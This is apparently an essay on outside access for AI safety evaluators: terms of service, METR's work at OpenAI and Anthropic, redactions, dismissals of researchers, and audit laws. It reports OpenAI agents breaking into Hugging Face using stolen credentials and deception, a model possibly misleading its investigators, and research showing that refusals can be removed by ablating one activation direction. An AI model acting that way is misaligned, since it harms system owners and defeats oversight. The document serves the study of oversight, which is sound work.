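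Special research access solves some of these problems. A filter that blocks dangerous answers makes a product safer, but it also hides what the model can do. A customer can't tell whether a model is unable to explain how to make a nerve agent or is only blocked by a good filter, which matters once somebody gets around the filter. Early access also lets outsiders find faults while the developer can still fix them cheaply. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in this way in 2026, according to METR's *Updates*.

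Some questions concern the company more than the model. Developers use AI agents internally and monitor them for misbehavior with systems that customers never use. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses, which METR reported in March 2026. In October METR reported similar results from three weeks at OpenAI.

Researchers have the most freedom with models whose weights they can download. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open models that developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. They compared the models' internal activity on harmful and harmless requests and found one consistent difference. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing, and when they added it, the models refused harmless requests as well. This required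 reading and altering the models' internal calculations, which an ordinary interface does not allow. Anyone can download the same models to check the result.

Open models resemble corn lines whose legal protection has expired. Scientists may do almost anything with either, but both lag behind the best products on the market, so findings about open models may not apply to the models that worry people most. Developers have a good reason not to release the weights of their best models, since nobody can recall them once a criminal has a copy. Before releasing two open models called gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI trained copies of them to be as dangerous as it could, to see what a malicious user might achieve. METR reviewed the method and published its recommendations along with OpenAI's response.

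### Terms of service

The terms in force at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in 2025 each included restrictions that covered ordinary safety work, although AI companies have not banned research outright the way seed contracts did.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all restricted attempts to get round a model's safeguards. OpenAI's terms of use forbade users to bypass "any protective measures or safety mitigations". Google's policy forbade circumventing safety filters, but Google reserved the right to make exceptions for scientific or educational purposes. Anthropic's policy made an exception for people it had authorised. Researchers have to try to defeat safeguards to find out whether they work, so these rules forbade them to run such tests without the company's agreement.

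All three also restricted the use of their services to build competing models. The restriction is meant to stop rivals from copying a model by training on its answers, but safety researchers use the same technique to study how traits pass from one model to another. OpenAI's terms for individual users also banned extracting output automatically. Google's cloud terms let customers publish benchmark results if they gave enough detail for others to repeat the test. That condition is reasonable, and the terms are more generous than Syngenta's ban on comparing its seed with a rival's.

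An AI company can enforce its terms by closing a researcher's account, whereas a seed company had to find the scientist and go to court. In September 2024 OpenAI emailed people who had asked its new o1 model about its hidden reasoning, warning that they could lose access if they committed further violations. One recipient, who managed a Mozilla programme that pays people to find faults in AI systems, complained that the warning hindered safety testing.

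In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI developers to promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and disclose faults responsibly. Companies already made similar promises to people who look for ordinary software bugs. The paper also asked developers to protect researchers from losing their accounts, for example by letting universities or other independent bodies vouch for them, or by giving suspended users a fair appeal. More than 300 people signed an open letter in support.

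Researchers also asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from the copyright rule against breaking digital locks, so that they could test AI models for bias and other harms. The office recommended against it in October 2024, reasoning that the obstacles came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms. So even with an exemption, researchers would have depended on the companies for their accounts.

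Developers mostly responded with bounties. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who could get its ChatGPT agent to answer ten forbidden questions about biology and chemistry with a single universal prompt. This was a sensible way to find holes in a filter, but it wasn't independent testing, because OpenAI wrote the questions, chose who could take part, and controlled publication through a confidentiality agreement that participants had to sign.

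The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed, comes closest to the promise that Longpre and colleagues wanted. Signatories agree not to retaliate, legally or by technical means, against independent evaluators who test a model and publish what they find. Evaluators must follow the company's disclosure procedure and avoid disrupting the service or misusing personal data. The company may not train on the tests without permission or, except in unusual cases, delay publication for more than 30 working days. But companies choose the evaluators from those who apply, so a researcher they reject is in much the same position as a crop scientist whose university has no blanket research agreement.

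### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders study how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms and findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them worked for METR and the third came from Redwood Research. The three took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

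The team and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six came close to questions that METR had published the day before as a guide for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. Three subjects from METR's guide were left out:

- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
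- how training had produced the behaviour, and how OpenAI could correct it

The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes.

These exclusions limit what anyone can learn from the report about the next model. If a particular kind of training taught the agents to cheat, other models trained in the same way may have learned it too. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation would look for such causes and could take weeks or months. Six days on site was too short for that, so the narrow scope was partly a practical choice.

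OpenAI first planned a two-day visit. It provided about 285 transcripts, which are records of what individual agents did and reasoned. It had selected them by searching for signs of the break-in. The researchers noted in their drafts that the data was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board where they coordinated. To check this set for gaps, the researchers picked 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's activity.

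The extra visits improved the findings. Until the third one, the researchers thought a recurring word in the agents' messages meant a phase of a shared project. It was actually the name of an agent that helped organise the others.

The outside researchers still could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems for it. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

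Some transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short chunks of text that models process, so AI agents had to do most of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent using stolen credentials had acted deceptively. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had misled them on purpose. They could have avoided this conflict of interest by using another company's model, but OpenAI would have had to share its transcripts with a competitor.

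OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except the general scope and terms of the work. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and the researchers paraphrased some of the others. They said they had flagged in the text any other removals that were important to their conclusions.

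They admit in a footnote that they worried a harsh report would discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. The corn insect specialists who complained to the EPA in 2009 were under similar pressure. METR got more data through a good working relationship, which it could have damaged by being too critical.

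The investigation was only partly independent by the definition of independent testing. The researchers chose their methods and reached their own conclusions, but OpenAI helped set the questions and could edit what the public read. By comparison, American air crash investigators can legally demand evidence, and an airline cannot rule a possible cause out of scope.

### Redactions at Anthropic

METR's work with Anthropic began on a smaller scale. In 2025 Anthropic argued in a report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without the confidential parts. METR has since reviewed several more of the company's risk reports.

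Some reviews have been critical. In May 2026 METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought that one part of Anthropic's case, a survey of how staff used its model, provided little evidence because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of some of these reviews. One was *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which disclosed this right and the company's right to redact any part of the text. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They had read only the internal version of the risk report, so they could judge whether its argument was coherent but not whether the underlying data was correct.

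On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced broader terms, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says a METR team now had access much like an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people received company equipment and desks. The company gave up its veto over METR's published risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), but kept the right to redact sensitive information.

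METR used that access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. That is nearly 140 days of work, compared with at most 18 on site at OpenAI. METR interviewed staff about 15 times and saw internal figures on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It again accepted free use of the models but no payment.

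METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

The published evidence is weaker than the conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The remaining evidence was chiefly an index that combines models' scores on many tests. By METR's main calculation, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable calculations gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. A reader with only these numbers could believe that progress had barely sped up or that its pace had nearly tripled. METR presumably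 narrowed the range with the redacted evidence, though it added that much of this evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

According to METR, Anthropic said it had redacted confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR could say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the confidential details.

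This right to report redactions improves on what the crop scientists had. When Pioneer's contracts stopped university laboratories from publishing the lady beetle deaths they had found, outsiders did not know there was a result to ask about. Under METR's terms, the laboratories could at least have announced that they had tested the corn and that the company had withheld a finding. That would have given the EPA a reason to demand the finding.

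On the same day, METR also used its access to review Anthropic's risk assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's view that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders thus learned of a dispute that they could not have discovered through the public interface.

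The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the study. His *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepted the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, though he would have liked fewer. He wanted Congress to demand the full version. A congressional committee could subpoena the evidence and judge it in private, so the public would not have to trust either METR or the company.

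### OpenAI's dismissals

Outside evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. By 2 October 2026 OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, after an internal investigation. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cited reports that some of the information allegedly shared may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

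A week later the three published a letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI, and the company responded. Chan (2026) gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI accused the researchers of a "breach of trust" and of violating clear policies on handling sensitive information, but did not say which information or which policies. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

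Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job, and said he had received no further details. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitment to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

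Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still send it something the company has told staff not to share, and a company can apply a genuine rule more strictly to people who have become inconvenient. The public evidence doesn't settle which account is closer to the truth. OpenAI could strengthen its case without publishing secrets by showing the rule and the messages to a neutral outsider, but there is no sign that it has.

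The dismissals could make outside investigations harder even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. The letter warned that they had discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company. An engineer who doesn't know exactly what Korbak did wrong will probably say less to the next investigator. Outsiders could not tell from shorter answers whether staff had nothing to add or were afraid to add it.

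METR and Redwood kept some access. METR published the results of their three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring system on 22 October. But they may have finished the work before the dismissals, so its publication does not show that employees remained as candid afterwards.

Since January 2026, California law has barred large AI developers from punishing safety staff who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager. The law does not mention evaluators such as METR, so an employee who speaks to one relies on the company's permission.

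### Developers' reasons for limits

Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious people and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Its alternative is to show the evidence to evaluators and let them publish their conclusions.

Seed companies also cited commercial secrecy, which was a poor reason for blocking yield trials. Secrecy is sometimes a better reason in AI. METR wanted to know how fast Anthropic's research was going and why, and the best evidence for that is also what a competitor would most want. At OpenAI, the researchers were studying how agents had misbehaved, and they reported no redactions that mattered to their conclusions beyond those flagged in the text. How much a company can reasonably withhold therefore depends on the question, and the need to protect training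 methods doesn't justify hiding a model's failures.

Developers also fear leaks. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had mistakenly left exposed. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security. A small nonprofit that holds several developers' secrets is an obvious target, which is a reason to have evaluators work on the developers' premises and machines.

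Limits on testing through the public interface have a different justification. A safety researcher trying to extract instructions for a weapon sends much the same requests as someone who wants the weapon, and the company can't tell from the text which is which. This is a reason for companies to check who researchers are before lifting the restrictions, but not to decide which results they may publish.

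Developers reasonably want skilled evaluators, and Anthropic lists expertise among its requirements. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Inspection on company premises does worst on repeatability, since nobody else can rerun work such as METR's analysis of Anthropic's data. Any competent laboratory can rerun a test on an open model.

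The company also picks the evaluator, so an outside researcher with an awkward question has no access without an invitation. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company, and METR refuses money from frontier developers and donations from their employees. Anthropic has also chosen to work with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is talking to others.

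### Access backed by law

Government testing of frontier models doesn't always rest on a legal right. Since 2024, the UK AI Security Institute has tested leading models before their release, often with safeguards removed. It has more staff and money for this than any nonprofit, and it can look at secrets that a developer would not want published. But developers give it access by agreement, and no British law requires them to. A government is harder to refuse than a university, which may be why the arrangement has lasted.

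In the United States, companies similarly pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic cited the accord when it opened its offices to METR. The public can hold a company to such a pledge, but the company still decides which evaluator to invite and what to show.

The European Union has gone furthest towards compelling developers to allow outside testing. Under its AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can order the developer to provide access, including to source code, and fine developers that refuse. These powers took effect in August 2026. METR has a small contract to advise the office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems.

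The code of practice adds routine duties for companies that sign it. They must have independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. They must also give a suitable number of outsiders free access to check models after release, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that do not sign must still show the AI Office in some other way that they comply with the law.

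American states have mostly required disclosure. California's 2025 law makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and say how far they used outside evaluators, so a company could comply by reporting that it used none. The governor had vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required annual outside audits. New York's law also relies on published plans and incident reports.

Illinois has passed a law that requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The requirement removes a company's power to refuse an inspection, which the insect scientists never managed to do with seed contracts. The audits' independence will depend on who picks the auditors and how much they may publish. Companies usually choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, which gives auditors who want next year's contract a reason to go easy on them. METR avoids that problem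 by refusing the companies' money, but it depends on donors instead, and its six people at Anthropic were studying only one company.
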